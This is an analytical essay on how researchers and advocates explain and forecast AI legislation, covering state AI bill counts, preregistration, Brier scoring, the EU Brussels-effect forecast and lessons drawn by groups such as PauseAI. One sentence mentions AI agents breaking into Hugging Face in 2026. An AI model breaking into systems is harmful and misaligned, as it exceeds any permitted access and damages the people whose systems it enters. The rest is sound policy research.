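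Some differences between studies come from the lists of bills they use. For 2025, the Consumer Federation of America (2025) counted 1,065 active AI bills and 219 signed laws, a passage rate of 21 per cent, using a database from Vanderbilt University. UC Davis' *How Does Presidential Order on AI Regulation Affect States?* reports 1,116 bills and only 175 laws for 2020 to 2025. The UC Davis team began with the NCSL database, which Parinandi and colleagues had used for earlier years, and removed nearly 400 of its 1,500 bills because they were unrelated to AI. Two teams using different lists could run the same model and still disagree about which states had adopted any AI laws.

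Findings about party seem to depend most on the year studied. The adoption model ends in 2022, before the month-by-month record of ChatGPT's effect on legislatures, and Parinandi said in the 2025 interview that the study was "already dated". Denford and colleagues expected leadership on AI policy to stay clustered in wealthy Democratic states, and planned to repeat their analysis once the 2026 sessions ended. No replication seems to have appeared by early December.

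A count of the laws enacted in the first half of 2026 is a partial substitute. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July. About 69 per cent of the 16 states under full Democratic control had enacted at least one, compared with 61 per cent of the 23 under full Republican control. The gap would have closed if two more Republican states had enacted one. The subjects of the laws also changed. In 2025 only California and New York, both Democratic, passed laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. In 2026, six Democratic and eight Republican states passed such laws or similar ones. It would have been hard to predict this with a model fitted to the earlier years.

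Brennen also checked whether the threat to withhold federal broadband money had discouraged states from passing AI laws. States without a new AI law stood to receive $920.9 million on average, compared with $742.2 million for states with one, as one would expect if the threat had worked. But California had not yet enacted an AI law that year and was widely expected to. Counting it among the states with a new law reverses the difference, with averages of $779.6 million for states without one and $873.7 million for states with one.

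## Stating the explanation before the outcome

The researchers who modelled state AI laws could look up which bills had passed while choosing their variables. The people who explained the moratorium's defeat also knew the result. Explanations like these, written or adjusted after the outcome, are post hoc. An explanation is pre-specified if its author wrote down the variables, coding and predictions before the result was known.

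### What hindsight does to an explanation

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and judge how probable each of four endings had been. He told some readers that one of the endings had happened. They rated it as more probable than other readers did, even when it had not happened, and they could not set the information aside when asked to. Someone who knows that the Senate dropped the moratorium will probably see the quarrel among Republicans as the obvious explanation, and may forget that the House had just passed the moratorium.

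Knowing the result also affects which variables a researcher keeps. Someone who tries many will probably find one that fits by chance, which was also the danger in comparing eight jurisdictions. An honest researcher may try the governor's party, find that it explains little, switch to the size of the majority and then drop two unusual states, with a good reason for each step. But different results would have led to different steps, with equally good reasons.

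### Does a successful prediction count for more?

Many scientists give a theory more credit for predicting a fact than for fitting one they already knew, and philosophers disagree about why. In 2004, Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober explained it by the danger of overfitting, which means tailoring a theory to accidents in the data. Real data contain errors, and a curve with enough bends can pass through every point, errors included, and then miss the next one. Hitchcock and Sober imagined two researchers, Annie, who draws a curve after seeing all the data, and Penny, who draws hers after seeing only part of the data and correctly predicts the rest. Penny's success is evidence that she avoided overfitting.

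On this view, a prediction is valuable as evidence of how someone built a theory. If we knew that Annie had used a sound method for balancing fit against simplicity, we could trust her curve about as much as Penny's. Annie's might even be better, since she had more data.

John Worrall argued that a fact's support for a theory depends on whether the theorist used the fact to build the theory, not on when the fact became known. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein derived the right amount from general relativity without adjusting any constant, so the old fact strongly supported the new theory. If a theorist uses a fact to set an adjustable part of a theory, the fact supports only that setting. So if a researcher chose the threshold for elite division to fit the moratorium's defeat, the defeat is no evidence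 that elite division matters.

On both accounts, old cases can supply new tests as long as the researcher has not yet seen or used some of the evidence. For example, a researcher could write down what the German ministry papers from spring 2023 should contain if Mistral and Aleph Alpha changed their governments' minds, and then request the papers. Although the AI Act is two years old, this prediction could be wrong as easily as one about 2027.

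It is hard to prove that a researcher had not seen the evidence before making predictions. The researcher may have learned a file's contents from a newspaper and forgotten doing so, and outsiders cannot check. A dated plan at least shows when the researcher made the predictions.

### Preregistration without an experiment

Preregistration means depositing a dated plan for a study in a public archive before seeing the results. It is best known from medical trials, where researchers decide when to collect the data. Researchers who study legislation cannot decide that, but elections and legislative sessions have known dates, so they can register a plan beforehand. For example, before the results of the 2010 House elections were in, the political scientist James Monogan registered a design for studying the effect of immigration as an issue in those elections.

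| Part of the study | What a plan can fix | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | The rule for including a bill, and the date on which the list closes | How many bills legislators introduce, and on what subjects |
| Coding | Definitions, sources, and a way to settle disagreements between coders | Situations nobody foresaw, such as a sponsor changing party |
| Predictions | A probability for each outcome, and the traces that each rival explanation implies | Causes that nobody thought of |
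| Failure | The score or missing document that would count against the explanation | Whether the evidence will be clear enough to decide |
| Interviews and archives | Whom to approach, which files to request and what to ask first | Who agrees to talk, and what the files contain |

Researchers who work with interviews and archives often object to registering a plan because they learn by following unexpected leads. They can still follow those leads, record each change to the plan with its date and reason, and treat what they learn as an idea to test on another case. A more serious worry is that a researcher could register several plans and publish only the one that worked, so a registry is much more useful if it eventually makes every plan public.

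### The Brussels effect as a forecast

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) is the most detailed early forecast of the influence of EU AI law. It came out in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT and almost two years before the AI Act was final. The law professor Anu Bradford had coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. The effect is de facto when companies apply EU rules to what they sell elsewhere, and de jure when other governments adopt similar laws.

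Siegmann and Anderljung named five conditions that favour the de facto form: a large market served by multinational firms, rules stricter than those elsewhere, capable regulators, customers who do not leave when prices or quality change, and a high cost of making two versions of a product. A company that stays in the EU market will sell the EU version everywhere if this is more profitable than making a separate one. In symbols:

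R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

R₁ is the revenue from selling the EU version outside the EU, and V₁ is the extra cost of compliance on those sales. R₂ and V₂ are the same quantities for a separate non-EU version. F is the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules with the separate version, and D is the cost of maintaining two products. D is large if compliance means changing how a company trains a model, and small if it only means telling European users that they are talking to a chatbot.

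They described four channels for the de jure form. Governments may copy a law they admire, the EU may promote its rules through international bodies, companies already following EU rules may lobby for them at home, and the EU may make trade easier for countries with equivalent laws. They thought copying and international bodies were the most likely channels, and concluded that both forms were likely "for parts" of the EU's rules.

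### Which governments followed

Vietnam is the strongest candidate for a country that copied the EU's AI Act. IAPP's *Vietnam's first standalone AI law* calls its 2025 statute a clear example of the Brussels effect, and JURIST's *Vietnam implements sweeping AI law* says the content largely mirrors the EU's. But MediaLaws' *Does Vietnam's AI Law signal a new model of AI governance* says Vietnam borrowed the structure and terms selectively.

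The three descriptions could all fit the same text, so anyone checking the forecast needs a rule for what counts as a copy. One rule could be to look for three features of the EU law: risk classes based on use, a list of banned uses, and required checks before high-risk systems go on sale. South Korea has only the first. Vietnam has at least the first two, since it also bans manipulative AI. Japan has none. If one feature is enough, the EU model has spread to South Korea and Vietnam, but if all three are required, South Korea doesn't count.

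In a survey for CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, Anda Bologa found that few countries had followed the EU's AI Act. Peru had two laws that echoed it, and only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, though Canada's bill had already lapsed. Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore, Japan and Switzerland had chosen lighter approaches. Norway was writing the Act into its own law, but its treaty ties to the EU make it a poor example of voluntary imitation. The survey does not cover Vietnam's law.

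New Zealand and Singapore are informative because Siegmann and Anderljung noted that both used EU language in their early AI strategies, and said it remained to be seen whether similar laws would follow. So far, none have. Brazil's AI bill is still in the Chamber of Deputies, which did not hold a floor vote planned for 27 May 2026, according to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026).

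*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) coded individual provisions on general-purpose models in twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, counting the EU as one. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting). But only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. A study that counted the subjects covered would therefore find much more convergence than one that counted legal duties.

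Resemblance would not establish influence in any case, as Siegmann and Anderljung themselves pointed out.

### What companies did

The evidence on companies is weaker than it appears in headlines. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports on a Thomson Reuters Foundation data set of 2,973 companies. Thirteen per cent had an AI governance framework, and 53 per cent of those cited the Act. Of the companies citing it, 47 per cent had their headquarters outside the EU. The foundation called this evidence of a Brussels effect.

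The companies outside the EU that cite the Act work out to about 96, or 3 per cent of the sample. Hajdari writes that they have no legal obligation to follow it, but also that the Act binds foreign firms whose systems people use in the EU. Many of the 96 probably sell there. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* separates this legal reach from imitation by other countries. A test of the de facto effect must also separate it from voluntary compliance, since a company that follows the Act in the EU is doing what the law requires. The forecast was about what companies sell outside the EU, which a citation in a governance document does not show.

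*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that only Mistral, a French company, mentioned the Act in its privacy documents. This is slight evidence against the effect, since companies write privacy documents mostly to comply with data protection law, and a developer could change its testing worldwide without mentioning the Act in those documents.

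For general-purpose models, the outcome depends largely on D. Schwab and colleagues summarise both sides of the argument. Having two levels of compliance is cheap, because a developer can sell one trained model everywhere and write fuller documentation for Europe. But the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and customising a model for each market is expensive. Hajdari reports that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have aligned themselves with parts of the code. A researcher could test whether the code changed what these companies offer outside Europe by comparing their safety measures there before and after August 2025, when the EU duties began. The comparison is harder from January 2026, when California's SB 53 gave the same companies a reason to publish safety frameworks at home.

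### Marking the 2022 forecast

| Forecast in August 2022 | Situation in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiators may need one or two more years to finish the Act | They finished in spring 2024 | Right |
| Companies are likely to apply the rules for AI in medical devices and machinery worldwide | The duties for AI in products start in August 2028, and most AI in machinery is now outside the Act's direct reach | Untested |
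| Some developers of general-purpose models are likely to apply EU rules worldwide | Four large American firms follow parts of the EU code | Open |
| Notices about AI-made content may spread | The EU duties began in August 2026 | Too early |
| The federal US government is unlikely to copy the EU | Congress has passed no such law | Right, but a safe forecast |
| US states, notably California, may borrow from the EU | Colorado passed a law that lawyers called EU-influenced, then replaced it; California chose a different model | Partly right |
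| China is a likelier imitator than the US | China has kept its own separate rules | Little support |
| Brazil will probably regulate sector by sector | The Senate approved a general bill with EU-style risk classes | Wrong so far |
| Countries that trade heavily with the EU are particularly likely to follow it | Vietnam borrowed much and South Korea some; Britain and Switzerland chose lighter rules | Mixed |
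| The EU is unlikely to spread the Act through trade conditions | The Act has no system for approving equivalent foreign laws, unlike EU data protection law | Right so far |

The most confident forecasts went untested because the high-risk rules were postponed. Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation* notes that most other provisions, including transparency duties, started to apply on 2 August 2026 as planned, but systems already generating synthetic content had until 2 December to mark their output. Nobody could have measured an effect abroad by 5 December.

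Siegmann and Anderljung also missed American pressure for looser rules as a possible cause. They discussed a "Washington effect" only as the spread of stricter American rules, which they thought unlikely. By mid-2025 the pressure was towards looser rules, and CEPA's *The Washington Effect* describes the Commission weighing a pause while the Trump administration pushed for light regulation. The EU gave other reasons for its delay, so the role of American pressure remains uncertain, but a forecast that treated the Act as fixed could not allow for the EU backing away from it.

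The larger weakness is the vague wording. Siegmann and Anderljung called their conclusions tentative and expressed their likelihood only in words such as "likely", "plausibly" and "perhaps", without numbers. The CIA analyst Sherman Kent found in the 1950s that colleagues who had agreed on the phrase "serious possibility" had meant anything from 20 to 80 per cent. The report's prediction about notices also varies, from "a modest chance" to a "very weak" effect to "likely for some". And a claim that some part of a long law will spread to some country is almost certain to come true. A more testable version would be: "There is a 60 per cent probability that, by the end of 2026, at least five of the EU's twenty largest trading partners will have enacted a law with risk classes, banned uses and checks before sale."

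Rival forecasts did somewhat better but had the same problem. In June 2022 Alex Engler argued in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* that the Brussels effect would be limited. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, expected the Act to be influential but less so than EU data protection law. Almada's forecast has held up, although by March 2025 Almada already knew about South Korea's lighter law and Trump's return.

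Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, proposed a different theory, in which governments facing an uncertain technology watch one another and borrow selectively. The theory describes Vietnam and South Korea well, but Crum places it on one spectrum with the Brussels effect, so partial copying is compatible with both. The theories differ more clearly on whether the EU also borrows from other countries, as Crum expects it to. A test could look for clauses in the EU's 2026 amendment that legislators took from foreign law.

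### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Forecasts about laws can affect the laws, because legislators and lobbyists read them. Siegmann and Anderljung told policymakers worldwide that they might face incentives to make their rules compatible with the EU's. A government that believed this had one more reason to copy the Act, and copying it would have made the forecast come true. Crum notes that EU politicians have used the idea of the Brussels effect to present their own policies. The opposite reaction is also possible. Almada expected that some legislators might deliberately avoid following the EU so that they could develop local solutions.

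The same thing can happen to a single bill. If a respected forecaster gives an audit bill a 70 per cent chance, its opponents may hire more lobbyists and defeat it. To limit this, a researcher can publish the rules for making the forecasts but seal the individual probabilities until the outcome is known, and put a dated copy in an archive to prove that nobody altered them.

### Predictions about the 2026 state sessions

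In *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues published predictions for 2026 from New York University's Center on Technology Policy, including that companion chatbots would be the most active area of state AI regulation. In July Brennen reported that this had come true, with more than 100 bills introduced and 14 enacted.

The forecast was sensible but not very risky. California and New York had passed chatbot laws in 2025, and *6 tech policy trends to watch in ‘26* (Jenkins, 2026) also listed the subject in January. Which topic was "most active" also depends on how one divides the topics. *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* (University of Florida Public Utility Center, 2026) counted 223 bills in 2025 on governments' own use of AI, 113 on consumer protection and 72 on child safety. If legislators introduced as many bills on government use in 2026, chatbots came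 second on that count. At most 14 per cent of the chatbot bills had passed by July, close to the usual rate for AI bills, so the forecast was a better guide to what interested legislators than to what could pass.

The team also predicted that the divide between Republican and Democratic states on technology policy would keep deepening. On AI, Brennen found more agreement about topics in 2026, and the share of enacted AI laws with sponsors from both parties hardly changed (32 per cent in 2025 and 31 per cent in 2026). The prediction seems to have failed for AI, though it covered all technology policy and specified no measure. The failed predictions are useful because the team published them in advance. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Five Big Questions (and Zero Predictions)* offered only questions for 2026 because it considered predictions premature. That choice is defensible, but readers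 cannot learn from it which view of state politics was mistaken.

### Scoring a forecast

The standard measure for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and the sum runs over N forecasts. The best score is 0 and the worst is 1. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

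A low score may only mean that the event is rare, so researchers compare it with the score of someone who knows nothing but the base rate:

Skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / base-rate Brier score)

Positive skill means that the forecast was more accurate than the base rate alone. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* puts the base rate for AI bills at 12 per cent in 2025 and 16 per cent in 2024. Trackers' counts differ, so a forecaster has to say which tracker's count will settle the result.

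Suppose a structural explanation implies that 30 of 100 bills face favourable conditions, such as a sponsor from the party in power, and 70 do not. Nine of the 30 become law, and three of the 70. The favourable group passes about seven times as often, so the explanation is tied to a real difference between the bills. Whether forecasts based on it are more accurate than the base rate depends on the probabilities the forecaster assigned.

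| Forecaster | Probability for the 30 favourable bills | Probability for the other 70 | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the base rate | 12% | 12% | 0.106 | 0 |
| Says that every bill will fail | 0% | 0% | 0.120 | −14% |
| Uses the explanation cautiously | 30% | 4% | 0.092 | 13% |
| Uses the explanation boldly | 70% | 4% | 0.140 | −32% |

A forecaster with the right explanation who predicts too boldly can still do worse than one who predicts that every measure will fail. Political writers easily make this mistake, because favourable conditions can raise a measure's chance of passing and still leave it low.

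The cautious forecaster beats the base rate by 0.014. If the bills are independent, the standard error is about 0.010, so luck could account for the difference. With 1,200 bills, the standard error would fall to about 0.003. The true standard error is larger because bills in the same state share a governor and a legislature, so they are not independent.

Forecasts of very rare laws are harder to score. Three states have enacted frontier-model laws. If two of the other 47 did so in 2027, a forecaster who had given every state a probability of zero would have missed both laws but still have a Brier score of 0.04, which looks excellent. The logarithmic score is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so the penalty is infinite when an event given zero probability occurs. But two events provide little information under any scoring rule. A researcher who wants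 to explain frontier-model laws will learn more by writing down what each explanation implies about drafts, sponsors and lobbying in the states that consider such laws.

Prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Metaculus can provide a benchmark that is harder to beat than the base rate, but only for bills that someone has written a question about, and only if the researcher saves the odds on a fixed date. Odds from the week of a final vote will already reflect the whip counts.

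### A test for the 2027 state sessions

The design below applies these rules to a claim drawn from Kim's study of state bills, with a rival claim drawn from Khan and colleagues' findings.

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Claim | AI bills that put duties on companies pass more often if the main sponsor's party holds both chambers and the governorship |
| Rival | Such bills pass more often if they have sponsors from both parties, whoever is in power |
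| Date of plan | Deposited in a public archive by 31 December 2026 |
| Bills | Every such bill introduced in the fifty states by 31 March 2027, from one named tracker's list saved that day; identical bills in two chambers count once |
| Outcome | Enacted by 31 December 2027; a bill still pending counts as not enacted |
| Coding | Party control and sponsors on the day of introduction, from official legislative records; two people code separately and a third settles disagreements |
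| Probabilities | Estimated from the 2025 bills, deposited with the plan and never re-estimated |
| Benchmark | The 2025 passage rate for the same kind of bill, plus any market or Metaculus odds saved on 31 March |
| Success | Positive skill, with a 95 per cent interval that excludes zero when the researchers resample whole states |
| Failure | Zero or negative skill |
| Undecided | Positive skill with an interval that includes zero |
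| Test against the rival | The claim loses to the rival if adding party control to a forecast based on sponsors from both parties does not improve the score |
| Case studies | Two favourable bills that failed and two unfavourable ones that passed, drawn at random; the researchers write down the expected traces before they open the files |
| Secrecy | Rules public at once; probabilities for individual bills sealed until the end of 2027 |
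| Changes | Each one dated and explained; if Congress overrides state laws during the year, bills decided before that date form a separate group |

The probabilities come from 2025 because Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd years, so the 2026 bills are a poorer match. The researchers have to code sponsors on the day a bill is introduced because legislators often join once it looks likely to pass, so a later count would partly measure the outcome.

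The case studies are included because a variable can predict adoption well without causing it. For example, sponsors from the party in power may introduce milder bills. If the drafts and hearing records show that their bills passed for this reason, the structural explanation will be wrong even though the forecast was correct.

The test may well be inconclusive. Gluck and colleagues found 210 bills in 2025 that were relevant to industry. With that many bills, a lead as large as the cautious forecaster's would be about twice its standard error, and less once the researchers account for some bills coming from the same state. Repeating the test in 2029 with the same rules would roughly double the evidence.

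## Checking the lessons advocates draw

AI safety groups base their next campaigns partly on explanations of past ones. A group that thinks Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because it was too strict will draft a milder bill, while a group that blames a lack of public pressure will organise marches. If the explanation is wrong, the group will spend its money on the wrong thing. Advocates have argued for several such lessons in enough detail to test them.

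### A window that opened too early

The policy specialist Anton Leicht (2024) argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that ChatGPT's release in late 2022 opened a policy window before most of the large harms that advocates feared had appeared. Advocates pushed for binding rules anyway, and Leicht thinks this did lasting damage. Such rules impose paperwork at once, while nobody can feel the benefit of preventing a future disaster. Advocates also had to describe dangers that did not yet exist. Some officials came away with an exaggerated sense of how soon AI would help people make pathogens, and advocates lost credibility when later evidence suggested the risk was still limited. SB 1047 united opponents who kept fighting it even after its supporters made concessions.

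Leicht thought advocates should have concentrated on AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Leicht's reasons were that founding them met little resistance and that their advice would carry weight when another opportunity to make policy arose. Leicht also said that waiting for a better moment would make less sense if AI became dangerous in a sudden jump, with no smaller harms as a warning.

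Leicht called the window "too small for the ambitions thrown at it", and judged its size mainly by what advocates had failed to get. By the same reasoning, the window would have counted as large if Newsom had signed SB 1047. A researcher can avoid this circular reasoning by measuring the window independently of the results, for example with monthly counts of hearings, bills and leaders' speeches on AI since 2019.

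If those counts rose no faster after ChatGPT than before, no window opened in late 2022. The claim would also fail for any measure already under way by then, as most of the AI Act was. It would fail too if attention rose and stayed high, because a window is short by definition. A lasting change in politics would give advocates less reason to hurry or to wait.

The record since 2024 supports the third possibility. States have kept passing AI laws, and California, New York and Illinois all adopted their frontier-model laws after Leicht wrote. Leicht could reply that another window opened in 2025, but would need evidence other than the laws themselves to show when it opened.

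Leicht also predicted that SB 1047's opponents would be more effective against the next safety bill. Newsom signed that bill, SB 53, less than ten months later. It was much lighter, so the fight over SB 1047 may still have reduced what its successor could require. But Illinois has since enacted a requirement for yearly outside audits, which SB 1047 had also contained. The early attempt may even have helped, because the expert group whose advice went into SB 53 dates from the day Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

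### A movement before the window

PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, wants an international treaty to pause the development of the most advanced AI. Da Rui and Fournes argue in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that the capacity to turn a sudden opening into policy has to exist before the opening. They say policymakers already get convincing briefings but have no political reason to act on them. At a conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI but asked for more public support. Thomas Birkland's finding that disasters change policy most when organised groups are ready gives some support to the claim that this capacity has to exist beforehand.

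Da Rui and Fournes list five conditions for a pause: a visible public mandate, agreement among elites, political will in several major powers, a treaty design ready to use, and the capacity to act when an event creates an opportunity. PauseAI works on the mandate, the political will and the capacity to act, and leaves the rest mostly to experts and policy organisations. It could therefore blame any failure on a condition it had left to others. To make the lesson refutable, PauseAI would have to say how many organised supporters, in which countries, count as enough. Fournes, who leads the group, puts the probability above 80 per cent that ten times the resources would produce "a large, aligned and effective movement" in under two years, but he doesn't define "large" or "effective".

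Bricmont's remark is weak evidence, since a politician who was only being polite might have said the same thing. A stronger test would be to look for representatives who changed their position after their constituents organised.

Da Rui and Fournes concede that countries agreed a moratorium on human cloning without a strong constituency behind it, but reply that the incentives to continue are much stronger for AI. That is reasonable, but it limits the lesson to a pause, because governments have adopted lesser measures without a mass movement. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits insiders with gains including President Biden's executive order and Britain's AI Security Institute. It also calls such gains fragile, since President Trump rescinded the order. Perhaps organised supporters matter more for keeping a measure than for getting one. Colorado's first AI Act is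 consistent with this, because it had one registered supporter and legislators replaced it before it took effect.

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht argued that a mass movement would do more harm than good. Useful safety policies change with the technology, but supporters tend to see new demands as betrayal. A road safety campaign can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count the deaths, whereas nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Leicht therefore expected broader grievances about jobs, the environment or big companies to take over the movement. Leicht also expected opponents to call it astroturf (fake grassroots support), which would lead officials to discount genuine public concern as well. Leicht preferred narrow groups such as Encode, which campaigns on behalf of young people and co-sponsored SB 53.

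Leicht's main evidence is the defeat of the 2025 moratorium, which he attributed to senators' belief that the opposition was genuine. But a broad coalition also campaigned against it, so either public anger or organised pressure could have moved senators. If Senate aides testified that they had checked who was behind the calls, that would support Leicht's reading.

Both sides can now check their claims against marches in London. In February 2026 PauseAI and a new group, Pull the Plug, marched past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Attendance peaked at about 300, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen. PauseAI's British branch marched again in November. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put the turnout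 at around 1,000, but Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported "hundreds". Hundreds more joined a Pull the Plug march on 5 December, according to News' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026).

PauseAI would expect this growth, but AI agents broke into Hugging Face between the first march and the later ones, and news of the break-in might have brought people out anyway. The evidence on Leicht's prediction of a takeover is mixed. Da Rui and Fournes write that people who came to the February event because of present-day harms settled on a pause "of their own accord". But Transformer's reporter met a musician there who wanted licences for legitimate uses of AI. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on da Rui and Fournes' post, estimated that about half of new members cared much less about extinction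 than about other grievances. The November march called only for a pause, while the December march included data-centre opponents and called for "people-led regulation". So far, people with broader grievances have gathered mainly around a separate group.

The British government has not introduced a bill on advanced models, so larger crowds have not yet led to adoption there. PauseAI could run a better test. Its supporters use a tool to email politicians chosen by each national chapter. If a chapter randomly chose which of these politicians to target first, it could compare what they later signed or voted for with what the others did. Comparing places with and without chapters would be less informative, because chapters form where people already care about the issue.

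### Willingness to act

Movement builders also have to choose a message. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British research organisation that studies protest, ran a randomised, preregistered trial with 3,467 British adults to see which of 11 arguments about AI's harms made people most willing to act. Environmental damage did best. On an index that set its score at 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction 14. The lab also reports, in Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*, that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action.

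Because the lab assigned the arguments at random, the trial is good evidence of how each one affected people's willingness to act. It is weaker evidence about anger, which the lab measured but did not assign. Over a quarter of participants also signed a real petition, but signing takes little effort. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), another set of preregistered experiments, found no evidence that effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour were correlated. Ranking messages by their effect on what people say may therefore give a different order from ranking them by their effect on behaviour.

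*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a message test with 1,063 respondents, also found extinction the least mobilising theme, but it ranked jobs at the top along with risks to children, so the two studies disagree about jobs. The smaller study also argues that mobilising people around everyday concerns creates the conditions for "successful regulatory change". The data cannot support that claim, because neither study measured whether any government adopted a measure.

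Taking action is a long way from getting a measure adopted. On 26 October 2026 Robert Pownall petitioned the British Parliament in *Hold a UK-wide public consultation before further expansion of AI data centres*. About a month later the petition had 28,882 signatures, enough for a government reply. Parliament considers a debate at 100,000 signatures, and the debate is not binding.

An argument that fails to rouse the public may still persuade legislators. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* reports a claim by ControlAI, which lobbies legislators directly about advanced AI, that more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties support its calls for stronger safeguards. A group that dropped the extinction argument because of the trial might recruit more people but lose some of these allies. The lab itself had warned in a Manifund funding proposal, *how to mobilize people on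 ai risk experimental message testing*, that messages that work in an experiment may fail outside it.

### Protests against genetically modified crops

In 2023 a researcher on a summer programme studied Europe's campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops to see whether protests could bring about a pause in AI. The researcher spent 70 to 80 hours on the history, surveyed six historians, and spent about ten more hours on research into mobilisation to draw lessons for AI. The researcher disclosed having taken part in AI protests and was less confident about the lessons than about the history.

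GM crops are an attractive comparison for AI because powerful companies backed them too and they had caused no obvious disaster. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain. Several governments banned crops that the EU had approved, supermarkets removed GM ingredients, and from 1999 to 2002 the EU in effect stopped approving new crops. Small protests got a lot of press coverage. The researcher found this encouraging for AI protesters, but concluded that a pause was unlikely in the short run because they lacked political allies. Because the researcher sympathised with their cause, this unwelcome conclusion counts in the study's favour.

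The main weakness is that the researcher drew the lessons from one case, in which the protesters had won. The United States would have been a useful comparison. By 2018 American farmers grew more than 70 million hectares of GM crops a year, and European farmers grew less than 0.1 million. The technology was the same, so the difference must come from the places themselves. The researcher stressed that European decisions were decentralised, which let the strictest governments block approvals for the whole EU.

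The most important difference between GM crops and AI is what happens when officials do nothing. A new GM crop needed approval, so its opponents could win by preventing a decision. An American developer needs no approval to train a model, so a pause needs a new law, and supporters have to get that law past every point where someone can block it.

| | GM crops in Europe | Advanced AI | Effect on the analogy |
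|---|---|---|---|
| If officials do nothing | New crops stay off the market | Development continues | Weakens it most |
| Benefit to consumers | Small | Many people use AI every day | Weakens it |
| International rivalry | Limited | Many see a race between the US and China | Weakens it, above all for a pause by one country |
| Trigger events | Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep | None in 2023; the Hugging Face break-in in 2026 | Closer than it was |
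| Industry money | Over $140 million on US lobbying, 1998 to 2003 | Over $100 million for one network of political funds launched in 2025 | Undercuts the researcher's view that the AI lobby was the weaker one |

Data centres are a closer match for the GM case than AI models are. As Truthout points out, each one needs a planning application, a zoning decision and a water permit, so opponents can win by delaying. Seattle adopted a moratorium on data centres after residents sent its council more than 96,000 emails. The lesson of the GM protests may hold for campaigns like that one, but a local ban on data centres imposes no duties on the companies that develop models.

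### Recurring faults

The easiest error to catch is a claimed cause that came after its effect. *Effective AI Outreach*, a post for AI safety campaigners, credits Fridays for Future and Extinction Rebellion with helping to bring about the 2015 Paris climate agreement, but both groups began in 2018. In an article on AI protest, Waging Nonviolence (2025) linked San Francisco's ban on facial recognition to anger over the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit, but the city passed its ban in May 2019 and police arrested Williams in January 2020. More often the claimed cause did come first, but that is only weak evidence that it had an effect. Seattle's council might have acted without the emails, and only councillors' earlier statements could help settle whether it would have.

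Advocates also tend to study successful movements. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI's British branch, told Transformer that the campaign against slavery changed public opinion "very quickly", though the 1807 ban on the slave trade came two decades after the campaign's main committee was founded. In its Manifund proposal, Social Change Lab planned to compare past technology movements that had "successfully mobilized". Comparing only such movements cannot show how they differ from those that failed. The comparison should also treat recruiting people and changing policy as separate outcomes, because the American movement against nuclear weapons reached the most people when it had the least chance of changing policy.

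Accounts of why a measure was adopted often come from people with a reason to claim credit for it. Da Rui and Fournes describe PauseAI's achievements in a fundraising appeal written when the organisation was due to run out of money in October 2026. They write that its Brussels conference led Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, to suggest extending the EU's code of practice towards restrictions on development. This may be true, and a funder could check it by asking whether Benifei had suggested this before the conference.

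A subtler mistake is to change the lesson after each result. After the veto of SB 1047, advocates could easily conclude that early demands backfire. Once Newsom had signed SB 53, they could use the same history to argue that a failed bill helps a later one pass. Advocates should change their minds when the evidence changes, but they should count the old lesson as a failure and trust the new one less. A group can hold itself to this by writing down, before a vote, what it expects and what it would conclude from each possible result.

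Opponents of regulation make the same mistakes. In *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, Eastman (2026) dismissed the September 2026 AI protests as manufactured. But sincere protesters also print T-shirts, so the T-shirts in the headline are weak evidence either way. Records of who paid the organisers would be more informative.

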